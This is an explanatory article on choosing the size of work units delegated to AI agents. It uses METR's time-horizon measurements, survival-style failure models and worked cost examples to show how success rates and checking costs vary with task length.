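# Choosing the size of tasks delegated to AI agents from their measured time horizons

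## Why the length of tasks an agent can finish matters for splitting a project

AI agents can finish software and research tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days, but they fail more often as the tasks get longer. Anyone who gives agents a long project therefore has to decide how large each task should be. Since 2025, a measurement called the time horizon has been directly relevant to that decision. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the hours a human expert needs, that the agent is expected to complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

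### What delegating a unit involves

An agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, combined with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a program, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the work is finished or the budget runs out. The same model in a different scaffold is a different agent and may do better or worse.

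A unit is a piece of a project that an agent receives as one task and someone judges as one result. Delegating a unit means writing a brief, letting the agent run, checking the result, and joining it to the rest of the project if it is accepted.

The brief is the written instructions, context and acceptance conditions that go with the unit. It matters a lot because an agent starting fresh knows little about the project beyond what the brief contains or points to. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, describes the interface between the delegating system and its helper as "fundamentally a prompt". A machine can't enforce a prompt as it can the typed contracts between ordinary software components, so everything depends on how well the request is written. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) ("harness" is another word for scaffold) reproduces instructions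 for a model that delegates parts of its own work. They require each subtask to be concrete, well-defined and self-contained, and each request to focus on the output the delegator needs next. Where agents edit code, each one gets its own set of files to write to, so no two change the same file.

While the agent runs, the delegator can work on anything that does not depend on the result. The same instructions warn against delegating the one task that blocks all other work and then waiting idle for it to finish.

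A check is any procedure, human or automatic, that accepts or rejects the finished unit. The effort it takes varies greatly with the kind of work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, contrast mathematical proofs and formally verified code, which a computer can check, with open-ended research, which needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight.

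Joining the results can be as simple as merging a file or as laborious as reconciling five reports that disagree. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a scaffold for long everyday requests. A planner turns the request into an ordered list of subtasks, the system runs them one after another, and a final component combines the answers and attachments into one product. Each later subtask starts with the accumulated state of the work but not the full step-by-step record of the earlier ones. A handoff is a point like this, where one agent's work passes to a fresh agent through a summary or an artefact such as a file or dataset. The next agent has to rediscover or do without anything the summary omits.

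Tomašev and colleagues treat human and AI delegators alike, and they note that a coarse request may leave the recipient to split the work further. An agent that receives a ten-hour unit may pass parts of it to other agents, so the question of size can come up again inside a unit, where briefs and checks take a different amount of effort. They also insist that delegation assigns responsibility and authority as well as dividing the work. Somebody therefore has to answer for each unit's result, and splitting a project into more units adds to the results that need someone to answer for them.

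### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step method.

The researchers first timed people on tasks from a suite of about 170, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts. A task's human time, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do it, was the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would the ordinary mean. The researchers used estimates for 21 tasks without such timings. All task lengths from here on are in human time.

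Some of the tasks give a feel for the scale:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Write custom graphics-processor code to make a trading simulation about 30 times faster |

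*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper's first version, adds that ten minutes is roughly the length of the easiest meaningful step in a real software project, and one hour is roughly the length of the shortest job that has economic value by itself. Most sensible units of work to delegate probably take longer than an hour.

The agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and the researchers scored every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks graded on a scale, they set a pass mark that represented human performance.

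The last step was to fit a curve that predicts success from human time. For an agent with 50% horizon *h* and a task of human time *t*, the predicted chance of success is

*p* = σ( β · (log *h* − log *t*) )

where σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit supplies both *h* and β. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half, which is why *h* is the 50% horizon. For shorter tasks the bracket is positive and the chance rises; for longer ones it falls, and β sets how steeply. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through four fifths. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At that ratio, an agent that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks reaches four successes in five only on tasks of 80 minutes to two hours.

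The curve rests on the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, though the assumption is approximately right for other task lengths. The published figures also keep changing. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds models weaker where the work calls for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

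A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take people, not how long the agent can work alone. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running list of results, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour task might take an agent only a few hours. When a project manager plans a 16-hour unit of work for an agent, the sixteen hours should therefore be an estimate of how long a person would take, not of how long the agent will run.

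METR also distinguishes one long task from many short ones. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could take one each. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. It therefore helps to know which kind of project one has before choosing task sizes. Forty unrelated one-hour jobs can go to separate agents because no job depends on remembering another. Splitting the debugging job can lose the memory of earlier attempts, and Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, found that a single agent often handles such tightly coupled work better than several do.

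### Why neither large nor small units are free

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. The time-horizon measure depends on this pattern, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses it as the starting point for a model of failure. Large units also waste more when they fail. If the only check comes at the end, a wrong turn in the second hour of a 30-hour unit can spoil the remaining 28 hours of work before the delegator finds out.

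Nothing in the measurement makes the horizon the right size for a delegated task, so a 16-hour horizon is not a reason to cut a project into 16-hour pieces. An agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. One of the original work's main authors, in a note on its limitations (METR, January 2026), rejects even the weaker claim that one can delegate any task shorter than the horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially where reliability is critical and checking is hard. Others tolerate failure well because a bad result is easy to spot and replace.

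Dividing a project into smaller units makes each unit more likely to succeed and means each failure wastes less work. But every unit needs its own brief and its own check, and every cut between dependent pieces adds a handoff. *APWA* (2026), a paper on running many agents in parallel, points out that in ordinary distributed computing a programmer can define thousands or millions of subtasks with no noticeable overhead, while a language model can take seconds to write out a single one. Those seconds add up over a million subtasks, though hardly over ten. When a person writes the briefs and reads the results, the overhead is far greater, and it is noticeable with only ten units. The METR note adds that working out how much an agent speeds up research requires counting the time people spend prompting, waiting and checking output, which the time horizon doesn't include.

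The best task size lies between one enormous task and many tiny ones. It depends mainly on how quickly the chance of failure grows with task length, and on how much work it takes to brief the agent and check its output for each task.

### An illustrative project of 40 hours

Suppose a project would take a skilled person 40 hours, and that it hangs together as one piece of work but allows cuts at several places. The figures here are invented, chosen for easy arithmetic and not as estimates of any actual agent's ability or price:

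- The project takes 40 hours of human time.
- The agent has a local 50% horizon of 16 hours.
- Agent work costs $10 for each hour of human time it replaces.
- Each attempt at a unit takes $100 of a person's labour to brief and check, whatever the unit's length.

"Local" in the second premise means that the agent shows this horizon on the project's own kind of work. That horizon may differ a good deal from a published figure, which is a reason to be careful with published figures. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

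The $100 is a fixed cost per attempt, and each retry adds it again because someone has to revise the brief and inspect the new result. Holding it constant is a simplification, since reviewing a week's worth of code normally takes longer than reviewing an hour's worth.

These premises show, without any probability estimates, that one kind of cost rises as the other falls. The table lists the total cost if every unit succeeds on the first attempt, then the loss from one failed attempt that leaves nothing worth keeping.

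| Unit length | Units | Agent work | Briefs and checks | Total with no failures | Loss from one failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1 | $400 | $100 | $500 | $500 |
| 20 hours | 2 | $400 | $200 | $600 | $300 |
| 8 hours | 5 | $400 | $500 | $900 | $180 |
| 4 hours | 10 | $400 | $1,000 | $1,400 | $140 |
| 1 hour | 40 | $400 | $4,000 | $4,400 | $110 |

Splitting one 40-hour unit into five 8-hour units adds $400 in briefing and checking and cuts the cost of a failure by $320. That may well be worthwhile, because a 40-hour unit is two and a half times the agent's horizon and will fail more often than not. Going from 4-hour units to 1-hour units adds $3,000 and saves only $30 per failure, because the fixed $100 makes up most of the cost of a short failed attempt. At these prices, the delegator spends more on briefing and checking than on the agent's work when units are shorter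 than 10 hours.

The table doesn't show which of the middle rows is best, because it leaves out how often units of each length fail. The measured horizon gives the failure rate for only one length: a 16-hour unit fails half the time, losing $260 per failure. Estimating the rate for other lengths requires a model of how failure rises with length.

Someone sizing the units of such a project has seven decisions to make, in roughly this order, since most of them need an earlier answer:

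1. What horizon to assume for the agent on this particular work, starting from a published figure.
2. How fast to expect the chance of failure to grow with the length of a unit.
3. Which length gives the lowest expected cost, supposing for the moment that checks catch every failure.
4. What briefs and checks really cost, and how to adjust the length when a check lets some failures through.
5. Where in the project to place the cuts, given what each handoff loses.
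6. Whether to retry a failed unit, split it or pass it to a person.
7. When to revise the size as newer agents arrive with longer horizons.

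## Turning a published horizon into a figure for one's own project

A published horizon depends on METR's tasks, METR's scoring, and how long the tasks took people METR hired. Another project differs on all three, so its own horizon can be far shorter than the published one, and is occasionally longer. Estimating it requires a few corrections to the published figure, some of them little better than guesses, and then a record of how the agent performs on the project.

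### Where horizons stood in November 2026

By May 2026 the best models could complete most of METR's longest tasks at least some of the time, and METR warned on its running list of results that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Someone planning with the best current agents would therefore start from a headline figure of about 40 hours. The figure has to be for the model in use, because at that pace the leading model in early August had about half the horizon of the leading model in late November.

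The same update gives a reason not to apply the 40 hours to every part of a research project. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, following MIT Technology Review, connects this to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed. This training has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Deciding which of four ideas to pursue may take a person only an afternoon and still not be a task the 40-hour figure covers.

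Earlier figures show how much a published horizon can change while the agent stays the same. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, switched the software that runs them, and remeasured several models (METR, 2026).

| Model | First 50% horizon | Horizon on the larger suite | Confidence interval, larger suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
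| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, mainly because the tasks had changed, while that of one version of the older GPT-4 fell by 57%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

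The intervals are wide because there are few tasks at the relevant lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the 2025 results, counts 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which that year's leading models fell. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions, and the human times for the rest were estimates. In a March analysis of how modelling choices affect the results, METR (2026) says the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is often a factor of two in both directions. For a headline horizon of 40 hours, that gives a range of 20 to 80 hours.

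### The 50% figure and the 80% figure

A delegator who wants four successes in five might look for the 80% horizon, which is safer than dividing the 50% horizon by a standard number because the ratio between the two varies by model. The 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a quarter of its 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread of short forum posts, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of five and a half. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR first published a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly eleven. Dividing its 50% horizon by four would have given 72 minutes.

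The ratio depends on the slope β of METR's success curve. Solving the curve for a success rate of four fifths gives

80% horizon = *h* · (1/4)^(1/β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. When β is 1 the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of *h*, and the whole curve simplifies to

*p* = *h* / (*h* + *t*)

for a task of human time *t*. An agent with a 16-hour horizon then succeeds on 4-hour tasks with probability 16/20, or 80%, and on 8-hour tasks with probability 16/24, or 67%. This version is easy to work out by hand, and the examples below use it. The published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.6, a much shallower slope.

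Some of that shallowness comes from the fitting. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so a few failures there have a large effect on the fit and flatten the curve. METR tested this effect by changing all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitting the curve. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

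The curve can also hide a pattern that isn't a steady decline. A commenter in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a forum discussion of the Opus 4.5 result, pointed out that models in that family were more accurate on 8-to-16-hour tasks than on 2-to-4-hour ones. With so few tasks, this may be chance. Either way, an 80% horizon read from a smooth curve through such data depends a lot on which curve is chosen. Among the reasonable curves METR tried for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

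The 50% horizon is therefore the better number to use for one's own project. One can estimate horizons at higher reliability levels from one's own records, or from a model of how failure grows with task length (see the next section). METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks could ruin the result.

Much of the uncertainty behind a 50% success rate is about which units the agent can do, rather than chance variation between attempts at the same unit. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the suite: 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected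 if attempts at a task were independent. A second attempt at a unit the agent has failed is therefore less likely to succeed than the average success rate implies.

### Newcomers' hours and insiders' hours

METR's contractors were skilled, but they had never seen the tasks. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer with little context two hours. It says its times probably overestimate how long a professional needs for the same work in their everyday job.

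Most project estimates come from insiders. Suppose a codebase's maintainer says a change would take them six hours but would take a competent stranger 16, with most of the extra time spent learning how the code fits together. If the agent's horizon is 16 newcomer hours, the six-hour estimate gives a success rate of 16/(16 + 6), or 73%, while the 16-hour estimate gives 50%. The agent also starts as a stranger, so 50% is the better forecast unless the brief supplies much of what the maintainer knows.

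To make the estimates and the horizon consistent, one can either estimate every unit of work in newcomer hours and leave the horizon as it is, or keep the insiders' estimates and divide the horizon by the ratio of newcomer to insider time. The first method has the advantage of not assuming the same ratio for every task. A self-contained script may take an insider and a newcomer equally long, while a small fix deep inside an old system may take the newcomer ten times longer.

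### Tasks a program can score and work a person has to judge

METR's older tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and are scored by a program, whereas real work is messier. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in the suite. It later found that performance drops substantially when someone judges the result as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

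Hong's finding that even the leading models fell short on Epoch AI's own work also supports a discount, but it doesn't show how large the discount should be. The models were judged against a single high standard, which a model could miss narrowly or by a wide margin.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the discount by comparing figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI performance on their own internal work with METR-style horizons for the same models. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also reconstructs an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model from any company on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

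These ratios are too shaky to use as divisors. Naam derives the METR-style horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, not from METR's own measurements. The comparison is also at 80% success, where the choice of curve makes the most difference, and a large gap there doesn't imply an equally large gap at 50%. Naam also discusses the objection that some internal tasks may have been impossible, which a company's records would count as failures by the agent. Even after generous allowance for all this, a 33-fold gap is hard to explain away completely. A published horizon applied without adjustment to messy internal work will probably be several times too long.

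For some work, the published horizon is too low. Cotra mentions agents that have written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take people weeks or months. She guesses that agents already had a horizon of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software tasks in March 2026, when METR's measurement was 12 hours. A C compiler has a published language standard and large sets of test programs, so an agent can check its work at every stage. The size of the discount therefore depends partly on the delegator, who can often give a vague unit of work acceptance conditions that a program can check.

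### Work outside software

METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Its follow-up work found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from different starting levels. A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore very weak evidence of how long a task an agent can manage when the work is a legal memo or a market analysis.

Differences also appear within machine learning. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, most horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The public tasks included all five from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that involve improving a measured quantity. Opus 4.6 was unusually good at them. On one, training a small chat model by reinforcement learning, it succeeded every time, while its predecessor had failed every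 time. In a machine-learning project, units that involve improving a metric may well be able to be longer than units that involve diagnosing a strange result.

In some domains a horizon is useless for sizing tasks because human time hardly predicts success. Nguyen and Fithian cite Kwa and Cheng (2025), who found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work. If an agent fails 10-minute tasks and 10-hour tasks equally often, splitting the work into smaller tasks won't help, and the delegator has to find out what else predicts success. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports a milder problem with horizons fitted to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. These horizons rank the models sensibly, but their values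 depend on the choice of human baseline, the family of tasks and the mix of attempts, so they summarize one benchmark and are not constants of the model.

### The shape of the curve and the noise in human times

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, cutting a half-hour piece of a project into five-minute pieces probably adds almost no reliability.

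The longest tasks in METR's older suite were 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the same curve. Difficulty might flatten again or climb steeply. A 40-hour project is outside the range they examined, but one could divide it into 8-hour or 16-hour units that fall within that range.

The human task times are a less obvious source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates made without timing fall within a factor of four. Errors of that size can bias the horizons as well as add scatter. If a task labelled six hours really takes two, an agent that completes it appears capable of six-hour work, which pushes the 50% horizon up. If a task labelled one hour really takes four, an agent that fails it appears unreliable on short work, which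 pulls the 80% horizon down. METR's rough correction lowers the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with an uncertainty range from no reduction to 60%. Using other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. The two adjustments overlap in what they correct, so simply adding them would count some of the error twice.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that it widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, because random errors partly cancel over many tasks. Systematic errors don't cancel, so horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if all the people METR timed had been faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals ordinarily differ from one another. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found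 that taking the failed ones into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

### Estimating the human time of a unit

The discussion so far covers only *h*, the agent's time horizon. Using the curve also requires *t*, the time a person would need for the task being delegated, which has to be estimated because nobody will time a person on the task first.

The estimate should be the time a competent person with no history on the project would need to finish the unit of work successfully, given only the brief and the files the agent will get. It should include reading, debugging and checking one's own work, but not waiting for a training run, unless a person would have to watch it. The time someone took to finish a comparable piece of work is a better starting point than a sum of imagined steps, which tends to omit the things that go wrong.

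METR's factor of four is a reasonable guide to how far off such an estimate may be, though METR's estimators had more practice than most. If an agent has a 16-hour horizon and a unit is estimated at eight hours, the true length could plausibly be anything from 2 to 32 hours, which puts the chance of success anywhere from 89% down to 33%. Taking the geometric mean of three people's independent guesses would reduce the factor of four to about 2.2, but averaging doesn't help if all three have misread the same requirement. An agent can also supply a guess, and the project can judge how far to trust it by using its own records to compare the agent's guesses with the times people took on similar work.

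In any list of rough estimates, the largest are more likely than not to be too large, because a big overestimate is one way for an item to reach the top of the list. METR suspects that its time estimates for its own longest tasks are too high for this reason. When one unit in a plan looks much longer than the others, it's worth asking someone else to estimate it before splitting it.

A unit's human time also has to be the time for one connected piece of work. METR's thousand separate one-hour problems are not a single 1,000-hour task. An agent with a 16-hour horizon solves each problem with probability 16/17, about 94%, so it gets roughly 941 right and someone has to deal with the other 59. Putting 1,000 hours into the same formula gives a 1.6% chance of success, which doesn't correspond to any real outcome.

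Most real projects are partly like this. Cotra argues that a one-hour debugging job can hardly be divided, that the parts of an eight-hour job keep affecting each other, and that a month-long job can usually be split into pieces for different people. Very few tasks seem to be year-long tasks in the way that fixing one bug is a one-hour task. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would discount whatever the team could do in parallel. A cruder version is enough for a single unit of work. A unit with five independent three-hour analyses and an hour to write them up together behaves much more like several three-hour tasks than like one 16-hour task, so it's better to brief and judge the analyses separately, or at least record them separately.

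### Measuring a local horizon from past units

After a few weeks of delegating, a team has better evidence about its own work than any published figure can provide. The tasks it delegated came from its own domain and were as messy as its work really is, and the team judged the results by its own standards. A log of these tasks therefore already includes the corrections for context, cleanness and domain.

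The local horizon also reflects the estimator's habits. If a manager always guesses half the true time, the local horizon and the estimate for the next unit will both be half their true length, so the two errors cancel. This works only as long as the same person, or at least the same method, produces the estimates.

The log needs little in it:

1. Before a unit starts, write down its estimated human time, the model and the scaffold. An estimate made afterwards will drift upwards for the failures.
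2. Record whether the first attempt was accepted without a person having to redo part of it. If a fault turns up two weeks later, change the entry to a failure.
3. Enter each unit once. Retries of the same unit mostly repeat what the first attempt has shown, as the clumping in METR's data suggests.
4. Keep every unit in, including those abandoned halfway.
5. Choose a slope β, and find the value of *h* at which the predicted number of successes equals the number in the log.

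The last step is the standard maximum-likelihood fit for this curve when the slope is fixed, and a spreadsheet can do it. Evidence also supports fixing the slope. When METR compared ways of fitting the curve by how well they predicted results on tasks held back from the fit, a single slope shared by all models did best, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed its advantage over separate slopes. If over two hundred tasks are too few to estimate a slope for each model reliably, two dozen are too few as well.

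Suppose the team in the running example has logged 24 units (the figures are invented). With a slope of 1, the predicted number of successes in each row is the number of units times *h* / (*h* + *t*).

| Estimated human time | Units | Accepted | Predicted if *h* is 10 hours | Predicted if *h* is 16 hours | Predicted if *h* is 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
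| 8 hours | 9 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 32 hours | 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| All | 24 | 14 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 16.0 |

The team accepted 14 units, the number a 16-hour horizon predicts. The individual rows don't match exactly, which is expected with so few units in each.

How precise is the 16? The standard error of the natural logarithm of *h* is approximately

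1 / ( β · √( Σ *p*(1 − *p*) ) )

where the sum runs over all the units in the log. Here the sum is 5.1 and the standard error 0.44, so a 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by 2.4 to the estimate multiplied by 2.4, or from about 7 to 38 hours. With 20 units of a similar mix the factor would be 2.6, and with 30 it would be 2.2. Getting it down to 1.5 would take about a hundred.

Even this is optimistic, because it treats the slope as known and the human times as exact. With a slope of 0.6, like that of Claude Opus 4.5 as first published, the same log gives a horizon of about 20 hours and an interval from 5 to 79 hours. The central estimate barely changes, but the interval is now so wide that it is almost useless. A team with 20 or 30 logged units can expect to know its local horizon only to within a factor of two or three, and possibly four.

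The mix of lengths matters a great deal because the term *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when success and failure are equally likely. Units near the horizon therefore carry the most information, and units the agent is nearly certain to complete carry very little. A cautious team that delegates only 4-hour units might see 24 successes out of 24. That record is compatible with a true success rate as low as 88%, which implies a horizon of at least 30 hours if the slope is 1 and more than 100 hours if it is 0.6. The difference between those two figures comes entirely from the assumed slope. To learn what happens at 16 hours, the team has to delegate some 16-hour units, preferably ones that nothing urgent depends on.

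The team also can't take too long to collect its log. If the frontier horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the team always switches to the newest model, a four-month log mixes agents whose horizons differ by a factor of two. The scaffold can also affect the results. METR ran the same tasks on two systems and measured horizons of 122 and 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 94 and 78 minutes for o3. Those gaps were within the margin of error, although o3's average scores differed by more than chance would explain.

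Before there is any log, the team has only the headline and its own judgement. One way of getting from 40 hours to the 16 in the example would be:

| Step | Assumption | Horizon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Published headline | About one working week | 40 hours |
| Curve and noisy human times | Reduce by a fifth | 32 hours |
| Context | No change, because the team estimates units in newcomer hours | 32 hours |
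| Messier work, judged by a person | Halve | 16 hours |
| Domain | No change, because the work is software and machine learning | 16 hours |

A fifth is a moderate choice within the range METR found for its older suite, but the newer suite has longer tasks and may need a different fraction. The halving is a guess that suits a project made up mostly of well-specified code. For loosely specified internal work, it could be far too small a reduction. Dividing the 40 hours by Naam's ratio of 33 would leave 73 minutes. With so much room for disagreement, such a starting figure is accurate to within a factor of three at best.

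As entries accumulate, the team can average the two estimates on a logarithmic scale, weighting each by one over its squared standard error. Combining a starting figure of 16 hours, good to within a factor of three, with the 24-unit log above gives 16 hours to within a factor of two. The log already has more than half the weight, so if its estimate had been 6 hours, the combined figure would have been about 9 hours.

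For an 8-hour unit, the chance of success is 47% if the horizon is 7 hours, 67% if it is 16 hours, and 83% if it is 38 hours. A unit size that makes sense only at 67% is risky on this evidence, and the costs at both ends of the range are worth working out before choosing a size.

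## How the chance of failure grows with the length of a task

A log of two dozen units is too short to show how an agent's success rate varies with the length of a unit, so the planner has to assume a shape for the curve. The simplest assumption is that the agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task. The main alternative is that failure is most likely in the early hours. The two assumptions give similar success rates for units somewhat shorter than the horizon, but they lead to different predictions about the effect of cutting a long task into pieces.

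### A constant chance of failing

In his 2025 paper *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed the simplest model of how the chance of failure grows with task length. It comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The model uses the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch given no failure so far. Ord hypothesized that an agent's hazard rate stays constant throughout a task, with progress measured by the time a human would need. Radioactive atoms decay the same way, so the 50% horizon works like a half-life.

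Write *H* for the 50% horizon and *u* for the length of a unit (the *h* and *t* of METR's curve). The chance of success is then

*p* = 2^(−*u*/*H*)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon has about a 4% chance of failing in any given hour, whether it is the first or the thirtieth. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success: 71% at 8 hours, 50% at 16 and 25% at 32. Ord suggests this is because a long task is a series of smaller ones that must all succeed, and agents are not very good at recovering from a step that went wrong.

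Solving the formula for *u* gives the longest unit that meets a required success rate:

*u* = *H* · ln(1/*p*) / ln 2

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | With a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 83 seconds |

Above a 90% success rate, each additional nine (99%, then 99.9%) divides the length of task an agent can handle by about ten, because the chance of failing at a very short task is nearly proportional to its length. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take two days of work can reach 99% only on tasks that take a quarter of an hour.

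As evidence, Ord drew the exponential curve over METR's success rates for six agents and judged by eye that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, better for some agents and worse for others, with one adjustable number instead of two. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of a quarter is close enough given the noise, but the ratios for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are much further off.

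### Why splitting gains nothing by itself

In the running example, the chance that an agent completes the whole 40-hour job in one go is 2^(−40/16), or 18%. Suppose the manager instead cuts the job into four 10-hour units, gives each to an agent in turn, and checks nothing until the end. Each unit has a 65% chance of success, and the project needs all four, so its chance of success is still 0.65^4, or 18%.

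Dividing the 40 hours differently doesn't change the project's chance of success, because multiplying the units' chances adds their exponents, and the lengths always add up to 40 hours. With 40 one-hour units, each would succeed 96% of the time, and all 40 would succeed 18% of the time. If a team moves from 10-hour to one-hour units, its success rate per unit will rise from 65% to 96%, but the project will be no more likely to succeed.

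Under this model, splitting a task helps because the team can check the work between units. If someone catches a failure after the first 10-hour unit, the team redoes ten hours of work instead of forty, though the net saving depends on how much work the check takes. Splitting can also save calendar time if the four units don't depend on one another, because four agents can work on them at once, but all four still have to succeed.

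Splitting a task may also help because each new unit starts with a fresh context, the text a model works from. The constant-hazard formula ignores this effect because it assumes that hour 31 of a long run is exactly as risky as the first hour of a new one. That assumption is an empirical claim, and hour 31 could be either more or less risky.

### Evidence that the hazard falls

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard to change as a task goes on:

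*p* = 2^(−(*u*/*H*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's model. The hazard rises with time when *k* is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and falls when *k* is below 1, as it does for humans after infancy.

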